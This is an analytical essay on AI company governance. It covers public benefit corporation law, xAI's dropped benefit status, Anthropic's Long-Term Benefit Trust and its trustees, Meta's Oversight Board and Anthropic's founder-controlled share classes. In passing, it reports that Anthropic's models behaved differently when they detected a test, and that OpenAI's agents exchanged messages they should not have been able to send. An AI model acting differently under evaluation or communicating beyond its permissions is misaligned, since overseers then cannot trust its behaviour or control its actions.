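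The directors have to propose the change before shareholders can vote on it, so a hostile majority can't force a PBC to convert while the board resists. A company can also make the change harder for itself. OpenAI can't change its mission without the Foundation's approval, and Anthropic's founders have enough votes on general matters to defeat its ordinary shareholders. But the two companies made these arrangements themselves. Under the statute alone, a PBC has to satisfy only its own board and shareholders. The people it promised to benefit have no vote on whether it keeps the promise, and no official reviews the decision, whereas OpenAI's charity had to satisfy two attorneys general before it could restructure.

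Musk's company xAI has already given up its benefit corporation status, which it held under Nevada law, not Delaware law. It incorporated in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada's reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and publish a report on its public impact.

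xAI gave up its status as a Nevada public benefit corporation in May 2024. Musk was already suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, in a case before the one he lost at trial. The public learned of xAI's change the following year, when CNBC reported on Nevada's records, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, later absorbed xAI.

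It is hard to tell whether giving up benefit corporation status changed xAI's conduct. In its June 2026 prospectus, SpaceX described the "Unhinged" voice mode of xAI's chatbot, Grok, as a way to give users "greater flexibility and control". A benefit corporation could have sold the same product and described it the same way. The episode is better evidence of how little a company has to do to give up the status. Strict reporting rules accomplish little if a company can escape them by filing a form and nobody notices for a year.

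### The few listed companies

Stock market investors have little experience with PBCs. The ABC News report names three that are publicly traded: the glasses seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software maker Veeva Systems. Veeva went public as a conventional company in 2013 and became a PBC in 2021, after the amendments made conversion easier.

Their survival shows that investors will buy and hold shares in a company with this duty, but we can learn very little about Anthropic from it. All three companies are far smaller, and their public benefit and profit usually go together. Customers whose new glasses help them see, for example, are likely to buy another pair. An AI company may have to choose between the public benefit and billions of dollars or its lead over a competitor. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test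 will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She wondered whether American companies would loosen their safeguards as Chinese competitors offered models with fewer restrictions.

### Protection for cautious directors and careless ones

Supporters of the form think it protects directors who forgo revenue for the sake of other goals. Gadinis (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO puts AI accountability to the test*, noted that Anthropic's founders open their prospectus by describing how they held back their most capable model at the cost of "substantial revenue". If a shareholder sued over that revenue, the directors could answer that the law required them to consider more than revenue. They wouldn't have to pretend that caution was the most profitable course. This matters even if nobody sues, because directors take legal advice before they decide, and they have more freedom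 if their lawyers say they can choose caution without showing that it is profitable.

Directors of conventional corporations also have legal protection, though, so the PBC form adds less than it seems to. Delaware courts rarely second-guess an ordinary business decision that independent directors made carefully and in good faith, and a board can nearly always find some long-term commercial reason for avoiding a catastrophe. The PBC form helps most when the board has no such reason, or when someone offers a very high price for the company. Those cases may be rare, but they could include some of the most important decisions an AI company makes.

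The right to balance interests may also protect a company's mission against the wrong people. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the Harvard Law Review, suggests that the biggest threat to the missions of private AI companies may come from the people and businesses around them, not from traditional shareholders. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 supports this, since such a right would not have stopped the staff from leaving for Microsoft.

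The main objection is that the form protects whatever the directors decide. If a board reads a worrying safety report, the safe harbour covers it whether it delays the model or weighs the competition and releases the model the next day, as long as the directors have no conflict of interest and a sensible person could have agreed with them. Since experts disagree about how dangerous these models are, a sensible person could agree with almost any decision.

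*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares Google, a conventional company, with OpenAI and Anthropic. It concludes that all three end up putting financial interest first whenever there is a tension, because AI costs so much that they depend on investors. If that is right, the legal form makes no practical difference. The conclusion is too sweeping, since Anthropic's decision to delay its next model's pretraining by six weeks seems to have put caution before speed. But Lévesque's point about money still holds. The law allows a PBC's directors to disappoint investors, but a company that needs tens of billions of dollars from them for computers can't do so often.

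Gadinis, who is more sympathetic to Anthropic, thinks the company's structure can protect its promise but can't fulfil it. He considers monitoring the weak point. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that it doesn't monitor every use of them, and that it may lose track of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. These gaps also affect the safe harbour, which requires directors to inform themselves of the important facts reasonably available to them. A board can meet that requirement while knowing very little about what a model will do.

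Delaware law lets a PBC's directors consider humanity's interests but, like OpenAI's Charter, gives them no authority over humanity. The law leaves the directors to weigh competing interests, so it matters a great deal who chooses them. At Anthropic, a few trustees choose most of the directors.

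## Anthropic's trustees: how they are chosen and to whom they answer

Anthropic's 2021 deal with investors provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would later choose some of the company's directors. The committee was not due to elect anyone until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to redesign it with outside lawyers. In September 2023 Anthropic announced the redesigned body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would eventually elect most of its board.

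### Why Anthropic wanted trustees

Anthropic's argument began with externalities, the costs and benefits of a transaction to people who had no part in it. A factory's customers, workers and suppliers can ask for better terms, for example, but a family living downwind of its smoke has no contract to renegotiate. Only shareholders can elect, dismiss and sue directors, so the larger a company's externalities are, the less its directors' incentives match the public's interests. Anthropic thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology.

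PBC status allowed Anthropic's directors to consider outsiders. But Anthropic conceded that this status did not make them "directly accountable to other stakeholders" or align their incentives with the public's interests. The Trust would change those incentives, because a director who wanted to keep her seat would have to satisfy trustees who could not profit from a reckless decision. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of ordinary business and wanted them for rare events with very high stakes. For example, they might make sure that the company's leaders had good reason to check new models for catastrophic risks, even if a rival reached the market first.

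Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), three of the lawyers who designed the Trust, put more weight on profit in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They wrote that Anthropic's founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they wanted a structure that committed the company to safety and still let investors make money. Anthropic and its lawyers both called the Trust an experiment, and Anthropic said it was not yet ready to recommend the Trust to others.

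### What the trustees can do

The Trust is a purpose trust, and its purpose matches the company's. The trustees must see that Anthropic responsibly balances its mission, outsiders' interests and shareholders' financial interests. Their role is therefore not to advocate for humanity on a board that otherwise represents investors, and they would break the terms of the Trust if they ignored profit altogether.

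The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which lets them elect and remove directors but gives them no vote on general shareholder matters. In 2023 the Trust could choose one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money, with a majority guaranteed within four years. According to the pseudonymous forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the board had seven seats by October 2026. The Trust filled four, holders of common stock two, and investors with preferred stock one.

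The trustees can halt a model's release only through Anthropic's directors, whereas the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt one itself. If the trustees learned on a Monday that Anthropic planned to hand a very capable model to another company that Friday, they could try to persuade the four directors they chose. If that failed, they could dismiss those four and elect others who might vote against the transfer. They could not lawfully tell any director how to vote, because each owes a fiduciary duty to Anthropic and must use her own judgement.

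The trustees can respond to a plan only if they hear about it in time, so the Class T stock also entitles them to advance notice of certain actions. loops gave two examples from the certificate of incorporation: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could also block important decisions. Anthropic and its lawyers described only a right to notice, so any blocking would have to come from the directors.

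The trustees can also ask Anthropic for whatever information and resources they reasonably need. According to Morley and colleagues, the company may refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort that clearly outweighs the benefit to the Trust. These limits look sensible, and the right is broad, but trustees have to know what to ask for. OpenAI's agents spent weeks exchanging messages they should not have been able to send before anyone there grasped the danger, and a part-time trustee would hardly have thought to ask about it.

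### Who chose them and who can dismiss them

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Shareholders created the Class T stock with their money and votes, and the company's lawyers wrote the rules. Nobody outside the company and its investors authorised any of this, except perhaps Delaware, which accepted the paperwork.

Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Morley and colleagues compared this to the board of a nonprofit hospital, which also fills its own vacancies. Before choosing someone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views, but they don't have to follow them. The directors therefore have a say in who becomes a trustee, and trustees in turn help to choose the directors. This could help both sides find capable people who can work together, but it also makes the trustees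 less likely to pick someone whom Anthropic's leaders find very difficult.

Trustees serve for one year, and the others then decide whether to re-elect them. Morley and colleagues presented the short term as a form of accountability, because the other trustees would frequently re-evaluate each one. But this makes each trustee accountable to very few people, and when the Trust had only three members, each one's place depended on the other two. If the duty to consult applies to renewals as well as to new trustees, Dario Amodei also gets to comment every year on each of the people who choose most of his board.

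Nobody outside this circle can dismiss a trustee, except that a large enough majority of shareholders can rewrite the Trust.

### Who can take them to court

The Trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it. Morley and colleagues reported that the trust agreement instead gives this right to the company and to groups of shareholders who have held a minimum share of its equity for a minimum period, but did not specify either minimum. Enforcing a trust means holding the trustees to its terms, so a shareholder who merely disliked their latest choice of director would have no case.

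The Trust exists to restrain the company and its investors, yet investors can sue the trustees, while people whom a reckless release might injure cannot. If the trustees elected four directors who cared only about revenue, the people at risk would have the best reason to object, but investors might be delighted. If the trustees instead elected four directors who wanted to stop training models permanently, investors would have a motive to sue. They would also have a plausible argument, since the trustees are supposed to balance shareholders' financial interests with other interests. The threat of a lawsuit therefore pushes the trustees towards what investors want.

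Two attorneys general can act for the people OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to benefit. Anthropic's Trust seems to have no official in that role, because Anthropic's lawyers based it on a Delaware statute for trusts with noncharitable purposes.

### The record from 2023 to the listing

The first trustees were Kanika Bahl, Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny, Zach Robinson and Neil Buddy Shah, who became chair. Bahl, Robinson and Shah ran charities, and Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises governments. Christiano was an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, in September 2026.

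| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the first trustees | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank, joins | 4 |
| January 2026 | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
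| July 2026 | Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joins | 4 |

Going by these dates, the Trust has not had its full five members since December 2023, and for more than a year it had three. The other trustees can still act when a seat is empty, and a careful search can take months, but one might have expected a company that considered the trustees essential to its safety to press them to fill the seats sooner.

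A trustee who might one day want to work for Anthropic has a reason not to annoy its management, even if he owns no shares. Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). He had been a trustee for about seven months. Nothing suggests that he did the job badly or was looking for another one, and he may simply have come to admire the company. A rule against hiring former trustees for a few years would remove this reason to avoid annoying management, but it would also deter some good candidates.

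The Trust was also slow to fill the board. Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, joined in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in May 2025. Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in early 2026. Anthropic announced that Narasimhan's arrival gave the Trust's appointees a majority for the first time. This was well within the four years Anthropic had promised.

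The Trust's appointees lost their majority on the board when Kreps resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had still not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three elected by shareholders while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. As loops read the certificate, the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. There is no evidence that the board split between the two groups, and the trustees could have restored their majority whenever they agreed on a candidate.

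No disagreement between the trustees and Anthropic's management has become public, and there is no known case of the Trust removing a director. When Bahl and Robinson left, Anthropic (2026) published warm statements about the company from both, and Robinson wrote that he was grateful it remained "in the hands of leaders who care deeply about its mission". The trustees may have found nothing to object to, objected in private and got their way, or deferred to people who knew far more about the technology than they did. We can learn little from the lack of public disagreement, because any of these would explain it.

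### What kind of people the trustees are

In its prospectus, Anthropic described trustees with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four in office at the time of filing were Fontaine, Bernanke, Stubbs and Shah, who runs a global health charity. They are distinguished, but none made a career in AI safety. The last trustee who did was Christiano, who has left. Stubbs comes closest to having a technical background. He advises the US government on defence and technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists, and he uses AI in his research.

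The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its choice of directors supports him. Hastings, Narasimhan and Liddell know how to run or oversee large organisations, and Narasimhan and Liddell are the two members of the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan's experience is relevant to safety because drug companies spend years proving to sceptical regulators that a product is safe enough to sell. But drug regulators make the final decision, whereas on Anthropic's committee he has to help set the standard as well as apply it, in a field where experts disagree about what to measure.

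Anthropic created the Trust to make its board more independent, but the Trust also excused the company from a stock exchange rule with the same aim. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have independent directors on the committee that nominates new ones. It exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the Trust controls most of the board. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a report by Reuters, Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

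### The agreement that nobody could read

For three years, outsiders had to judge the Trust largely by what Anthropic and its lawyers chose to tell them. They could buy copies of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from Delaware, and at least one researcher did. Willison (2026) used those copies to show that the company's stated public benefit had changed after 2021, from "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" to humanity's long-term benefit. But the trust agreement was a private contract, and the Trust, unlike an American charity, did not have to make annual filings.

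The unpublished terms could have made the Trust strong or useless. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* pointed out that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the Trust, and that outsiders could not tell how easily. It criticized Anthropic for not showing that the Trust could do anything its shareholders disliked. In October 2026 loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might have limited which directors the trustees could choose. On 22 October, as the share sale approached, Bilanz still called the Trust opaque and its terms undisclosed.

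The secrecy seems to have ended four days later, when Anthropic filed its prospectus with 33 exhibits on 26 October. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists "the trust and founder agreements" as the last two. Anthropic blacked out prices and revenue targets in several commercial contracts. Rijo's list includes a stockholders' agreement but nothing called a voting agreement. The omission may no longer matter, since voting agreements usually end when a company lists its shares.

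Securities law therefore made Anthropic disclose the Trust agreement after three years of requests had failed. That law exists to inform investors, who had a little over three weeks to study the terms before Anthropic set its share price, and everyone else benefited only incidentally. If Anthropic had stayed private, it could have kept the agreement secret indefinitely while telling people that the Trust protected their interests.

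The public sees very little of how the trustees use their powers. They haven't published votes, minutes, their reasons for choosing one director over another, or a count of the notices Anthropic has sent them. Most of their public statements are quotations in the company's own announcements. The main exception is the closing commentary in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), where the trustees get two pages after the company has assessed its own progress. That would be a thin annual account even from a body with much less power. Daniela Amodei wrote in the report's foreword that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work", and Anthropic plans to publish the report every year. Delaware law requires only a statement to shareholders every two years.

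### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has a similar arrangement with a much larger public record. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who later helped design Anthropic's Trust, suggested in 2018 that Facebook create a kind of supreme court for disputes over what people may post. In 2019 Facebook put $130 million into a Delaware trust so that the new Oversight Board would not have to ask the company for money each year. It published the trust agreement before the board decided its first case.

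Meta's Oversight Board chooses cases from user appeals and referrals by Meta. A panel examines each case, and the board publishes a decision with its reasons. Meta has promised to obey the board's ruling on the specific post or account unless doing so would break the law. Meta can reject the board's broader policy recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly.

In the board's best-known case, Facebook had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The board upheld the suspension that May but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions. It gave the company six months to decide on a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. People who thought the board too harsh or too lenient could read its argument and explain where it went wrong. The public cannot similarly examine the trustees' reasons for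 choosing Hastings or for going months without replacing Kreps.

Meta's Oversight Board is also much weaker than Anthropic's trustees. It cannot dismiss a Meta director or block a new product, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes. When Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025, the Oversight Board could only complain afterwards that the company had acted hastily. Anthropic's trustees can replace most of the company's directors, but they explain almost nothing.

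The trustees have better reasons for discretion than the Oversight Board. The Oversight Board's panels can discuss an offensive post in public without much harm, but a published objection to a new model might reveal a dangerous capability, and a candid comparison of candidates for Anthropic's board would embarrass those who weren't chosen. These reasons don't justify saying nothing, though. The trustees could report how many notices they received in a year, whether they objected to any of them, and what they looked for in a new director. They could publish details later, once the danger had passed. The Oversight Board has the advantage of deciding separate cases, and the trustees could do something similar by writing up each major decision on which Anthropic consulted them.

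### Independence and representation

Trustees own no Anthropic shares and take no part of its profits. They are paid only for their time, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*. When it appointed Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees were independent of its management and investors. This is a real safeguard because four people who will earn nothing extra from a profitable release can judge its dangers more calmly than a founder with billions at stake.

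The trustees have no stake in the company, but that does not make them representatives of the public. A divorce judge has no stake in the couple's house, so both of them can trust her to divide it fairly. But she represents neither of them, and each still needs a lawyer to explain what they want. Similarly, the trustees have one less reason to favour investors, but their independence does not mean they know what the public would choose. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research and put many translators and paralegals out of work within a year. Disinterested people could disagree completely about whether to release it now. The four trustees all work for American institutions, and a translator in Cairo has no way to tell them what she thinks of the trade-off.

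Choosing a more varied group of trustees would help, but only up to a point. The Oversight Board's first 20 members came from every inhabited continent, and they probably noticed things a group of Americans would have missed. But Facebook picked the first few, who then helped it pick the rest, and nobody in Kenya or Colombia could vote out the member from their country.

Bernanke's two jobs illustrate the difference. As chair of the Federal Reserve, he was an unelected expert whose decisions affected the whole world, and the law protected him from politicians who wanted lower interest rates. But an elected president had nominated him and the Senate had confirmed him. He had to testify to Congress twice a year, and Congress could change the law that gave him his powers. Even this left out people in other countries, some of whom lost their jobs because of his decisions. As a trustee, he brings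 the same expertise and perhaps more independence. The existing trustees chose him after consulting Anthropic, and he doesn't have to explain himself to any elected official. Any change to the rules that give him his powers would come from the company's shareholders.

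## Who can overrule Anthropic's trust since the share listing

Anthropic's shareholders can change the rules that give the trustees their power. Since the shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the company's seven co-founders have controlled most of the votes, while owning about 9% of the company. The co-founders are the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, Jack Clark, Christopher Olah, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan.

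Anthropic began asking shareholders to approve this arrangement in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Its leaders had never had extra votes, and they owned less of the company than founders of other technology firms usually do, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Without a special share, their voting power would have shrunk every time Anthropic sold more stock.

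### Five kinds of stock

Anthropic now has five classes of stock. In the table, "general vote" means the vote on matters that go to shareholders as a whole, such as electing the three directors whom the Trust does not choose.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes | No end date |
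| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors, with a check on one of them | No | No end date |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No | When fewer than three founders have belonged to that company for 90 days |
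| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No | None reported |

The structure barely changed between drafts of the prospectus. Anthropic summarised it on the cover of the version filed on 26 October, and the summary in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, is almost word for word the same. Anthropic changed the planned timing for authorising the employees' Class E stock from "upon" completing the sale to "immediately prior to" completing it, so the employees would have their votes before the public owned any shares. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, found the same 50.1% and the same division of board seats in the final prospectus.

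Anthropic and the founders sold 980 million Class A shares instead of 825 million, at a price above the range they had announced, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The larger sale did not affect the founders' control, because new stock cannot dilute the Class F share. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of stock privately to seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, all of it Class N. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but their Class N stock gives them no general vote. Anthropic told buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

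### How seven founders cast one vote

The founders can use their 50.1% only if a majority of the continuing founders agree, which at present means four of the seven, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). If they can't reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to the other shareholders. For example, if three founders back one candidate for the board, three back another and one abstains, and Class A shareholders prefer the first candidate by 60 to 40, the Class F votes also divide 60 to 40.

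Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, but Lichtenberg noted that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say in the Class F vote. Each started with about 240 million shares, so the remaining 2% would be 4.8 million shares, worth about $400 million at the offer price. If all the founders gave away that much, they would still hold most of the votes while owning less than a fifth of one per cent of the company.

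The share lasts until fewer than three founders remain. If exactly three are left, any two of them make a majority and could control more than half the general vote at a company valued at $1.5 trillion. Those two could be the Amodeis, who are brother and sister.

After the Class F share ends, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of them up for election each year. KSL recalled that companies once commonly used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, since a buyer with most of the votes has to win at least two annual elections to control the board. The arrangement would add little to Anthropic's defences while the Trust elected a majority of directors, but much more if the Trust had also lost its Class T share.

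### Four seats, three seats and an exception

The Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and shareholders elect the other three in the general vote. The founders hold 50.1% of that vote, so they can fill all three seats whenever four founders agree.

Other investors lost a board seat in the process. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that when the company set up the Trust in 2023, it also created a seat for its later investors to fill. In October 2026, loops listed Yasmin Razavi as the director elected by holders of preferred stock. Investors who want a board seat now need the founders' votes or the trustees' approval.

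Anthropic described the Trust's powers carefully. It wrote on the cover of its prospectus that the Trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. They may not be a majority of the sitting directors, because vacant seats still count as authorised. Anthropic also wrote that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove these directors.

The exception applies to one designated seat of the Trust's four. A board committee can reject the trustees' choice for that seat, and can stop them from removing its director without cause, meaning without misconduct or a similarly serious reason. If the committee refuses, the employees decide by voting their Class E stock. The trustees can fill and empty the other three seats without anyone's permission.

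The committee appears to be the nominations and governance committee, and KSL named only one member, Daniela Amodei. She also chairs Anthropic's board and is one of the seven people behind the Class F share. She can't refuse anyone by herself if Trust-chosen directors hold most of the committee's other places. Otherwise, the founders and their allies can send any dispute over that seat to the employees.

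The exception covers one of the Trust's four seats, and the Trust has a majority of only one. If it loses the designated seat, it has three reliable directors against the founders' three, and the seventh director has the deciding vote. Before the listing, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston asked whether the Trust really elected a majority of the board, as Anthropic had promised, and answered "Kinda." The exception is a further reason to qualify the answer.

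Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. There is a good case for letting employees break this tie, because they know the models better than the trustees do and would be among the first to notice if the trustees had panicked or the founders had become reckless. But they work for the founders, and many own shares that a profitable release would make more valuable. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly the whole staff sided with the chief executive within three days.

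Anthropic's employees wouldn't necessarily do the same. Some have told journalists they doubt anyone can safely release the company's strongest models, and a secret ballot might show many of their colleagues agree. But an employee vote would still give a say only to more people inside the company.

### A release that the trustees want to stop

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a new model in three weeks. The trustees have concluded that it is too dangerous, but all seven founders want to release it. The three directors in the founders' seats favour release, so the result depends on the four in the Trust's seats. The trustees can't tell those directors how to vote, but they can try to replace the ones they disagree with.

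| The Trust's four seats | Vote on stopping the release | What the trustees can do |
|---|---|---|
| All four directors want to stop it | 4–3, so it stops | They need do nothing |
| A director in one of the three ordinary seats favours release | 3–4, so it goes ahead | Replace that director, and nobody can refuse |
| The director in the designated seat favours release | 3–4, so it goes ahead | Try to remove that director; the committee can refuse, and then employees vote |
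| One of the ordinary seats is vacant and the other three directors want to stop it | 3–3 | Fill the seat, and nobody can refuse |
| The designated seat is vacant and the other three directors want to stop it | 3–3 | Choose someone; the committee can refuse, and then employees vote |

If all four of the Trust's directors agree with the trustees, the founders can't use their 50.1% to overrule the trustees, because it doesn't let them remove those directors. Adding seats to the board wouldn't help either, because the Trust is entitled to a majority of the authorised seats, however many there are.

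The trustees are in a much weaker position if the director in the designated seat disagrees with them. They already have the other three seats, so they can't make up the missing vote elsewhere. They have to persuade this director, find a cause for removal, or win the employee vote. With three weeks to go, every delay helps the founders, and a vote among thousands of employees takes time.

A vacancy also helps the founders. Under the certificate in force in October, the chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing, Dario Amodei would decide, and the release would go ahead. If it did not, a tied motion would fail. The tie would then block the release if the board had to approve it, but allow it if management could proceed unless the board intervened. Frazier had seen no explicit rule giving the board final authority, so the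 founders would have some grounds for treating the decision as management's.

Such a vacancy is quite likely, since Kreps's seat was empty for months in 2026. The trustees might need weeks to find a suitable person willing to join a board during a fight with its founders. The four current trustees could also split two against two and be unable to act. They choose new trustees by majority vote, Zinner reported, and must give the nominations committee advance notice.

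Even a 4–3 vote might not be final. The founders would still run the company, and if the board dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, they could use their 50.1% to keep him on the board. They could also threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them, as happened at OpenAI. Each founder has nearly $20 billion in Anthropic stock and so has a strong reason not to ruin the company, but the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave also had valuable stakes. The trustees could best protect themselves by explaining their decision clearly in public, which the directors who dismissed Altman did not do.

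### Changing or ending the Trust

The trustees' opponents could try to change the Trust itself instead of fighting over one release. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions, built in from the beginning, that allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majorities would rise as the Trust gained seats.

The 2024 forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the worry that such provisions left the trustees with no real power over investors. That depended on the size of the supermajority and on who could vote. If 60% of the votes were enough and a few funds held them, the trustees would have had to keep those funds happy. They would have had much more freedom if it took 90%, because only their most unpopular decisions would have risked being overruled. A later addition to the post quoted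 a report that Amazon and Google had no voting shares, so they would not count towards any supermajority. This prevented Anthropic's two largest commercial partners from taking over the Trust, but it also meant that fewer shareholders would have to agree to overrule it.

*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the certificate Anthropic filed with Delaware, found that until November 2025 one way of changing the Trust's stock required, among other things, the support of 75% of the board, a majority of the founders' voting common stock and a majority of the Series A preferred stock, which early investors had bought. The founders therefore already had a veto over that route. On a board of five, 75% meant four directors, so once the Trust had chosen three of the five, at least two of its choices would have had to agree.

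By October 2026, according to loops, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave other shareholders no way to override the Trust. Turning the Class T share into ordinary stock needed the Trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. This was good protection, but it covered only changes to the certificate, not to the trust agreement, which was still secret. loops concluded that any means of dismantling the Trust must be in that agreement.

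Fortune (2026) reported in June on a law paper that described the investors' power to end the arrangement as a kill switch. According to the paper, Anthropic is a better model than OpenAI but has not resolved the conflict between mission and money. A kill switch weakens a safeguard, but OpenAI's investors and staff overruled its board in less than a week in 2023 without any formal way to do so. A rule that requires a very large majority at least forces investors to organise, agree and vote before they can get rid of the trustees.

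With the listing, Anthropic finally published the trust agreement, and outside investors lost most of their power over the Trust. With 49.9% of the general vote, they can't reach even a simple majority unless the founders join them or deadlock. The founders' company could reach a two-thirds majority with the support of only about a third of the Class A votes, some of which the founders hold themselves.

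The founders can't simply abolish the Class T share by amending the certificate. Under Delaware law, holders of a class of stock generally get a separate vote on an amendment that would reduce that class's special rights, and the Trust is the only holder of Class T. Any change to the structure needs several parties to agree, as Stokel-Walker noted. Anthropic has also planned for Class T ending up with somebody who doesn't share its mission. The directors would then still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, KSL reported. Under Delaware's law on PBCs, those provisions leave directors a great deal of freedom, so the provisions would be a poor substitute for the trustees.

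Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders would run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and that they and the employees could together overrule the Trust. They can certainly defeat it over the designated seat, and the board majority depends on that seat. The 2024 criticism, which was about investors, is weaker now. But the Trust was also supposed to restrain Anthropic's own leaders, who, together with their employees, are now best placed to overrule it.

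### What the founders' votes protect

Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that powerful AI should not belong to whoever buys the most stock. It has long said that its safety mission requires the founders and the Trust to keep control, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. In the prospectus, it called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

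Anthropic's share structure does protect it against a hostile buyer. If an authoritarian government secretly bought 51% of the Class A stock through a chain of funds, it would have about 25% of the general vote and could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes. At an ordinary listed company with one class of stock, 51% would usually be enough to replace the whole board. The founders can also ignore shareholders who want them to release a model early or cut spending on safety.

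Many other technology founders have arranged to keep control, although Anthropic gives a more unusual reason for it. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, quoted by Lichtenberg. Since 1980, such companies have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while technology companies with a single class have lagged comparable stocks slightly. This may be because founders with control make better long-term decisions, or because only the founders of very promising companies can persuade investors to accept so few votes. The figures measure only returns to shareholders, so they don't show whether founder control is good for anyone else.

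Critics can reply that the structure keeps out a bad buyer but does nothing about bad judgement by the founders. The founders sold nearly $2 billion of stock in the offering and kept far more, so they have a bigger financial interest in the next release than almost anyone. Their pledge to give away 80% reduces but doesn't remove that interest, and people can also be attached to their own company for reasons other than money. If all seven wrongly convinced themselves that a model was safe, shareholders could not outvote them. Only the Trust's directors could stop them, and the designated seat gives the founders a chance to prevent the directors from doing so.

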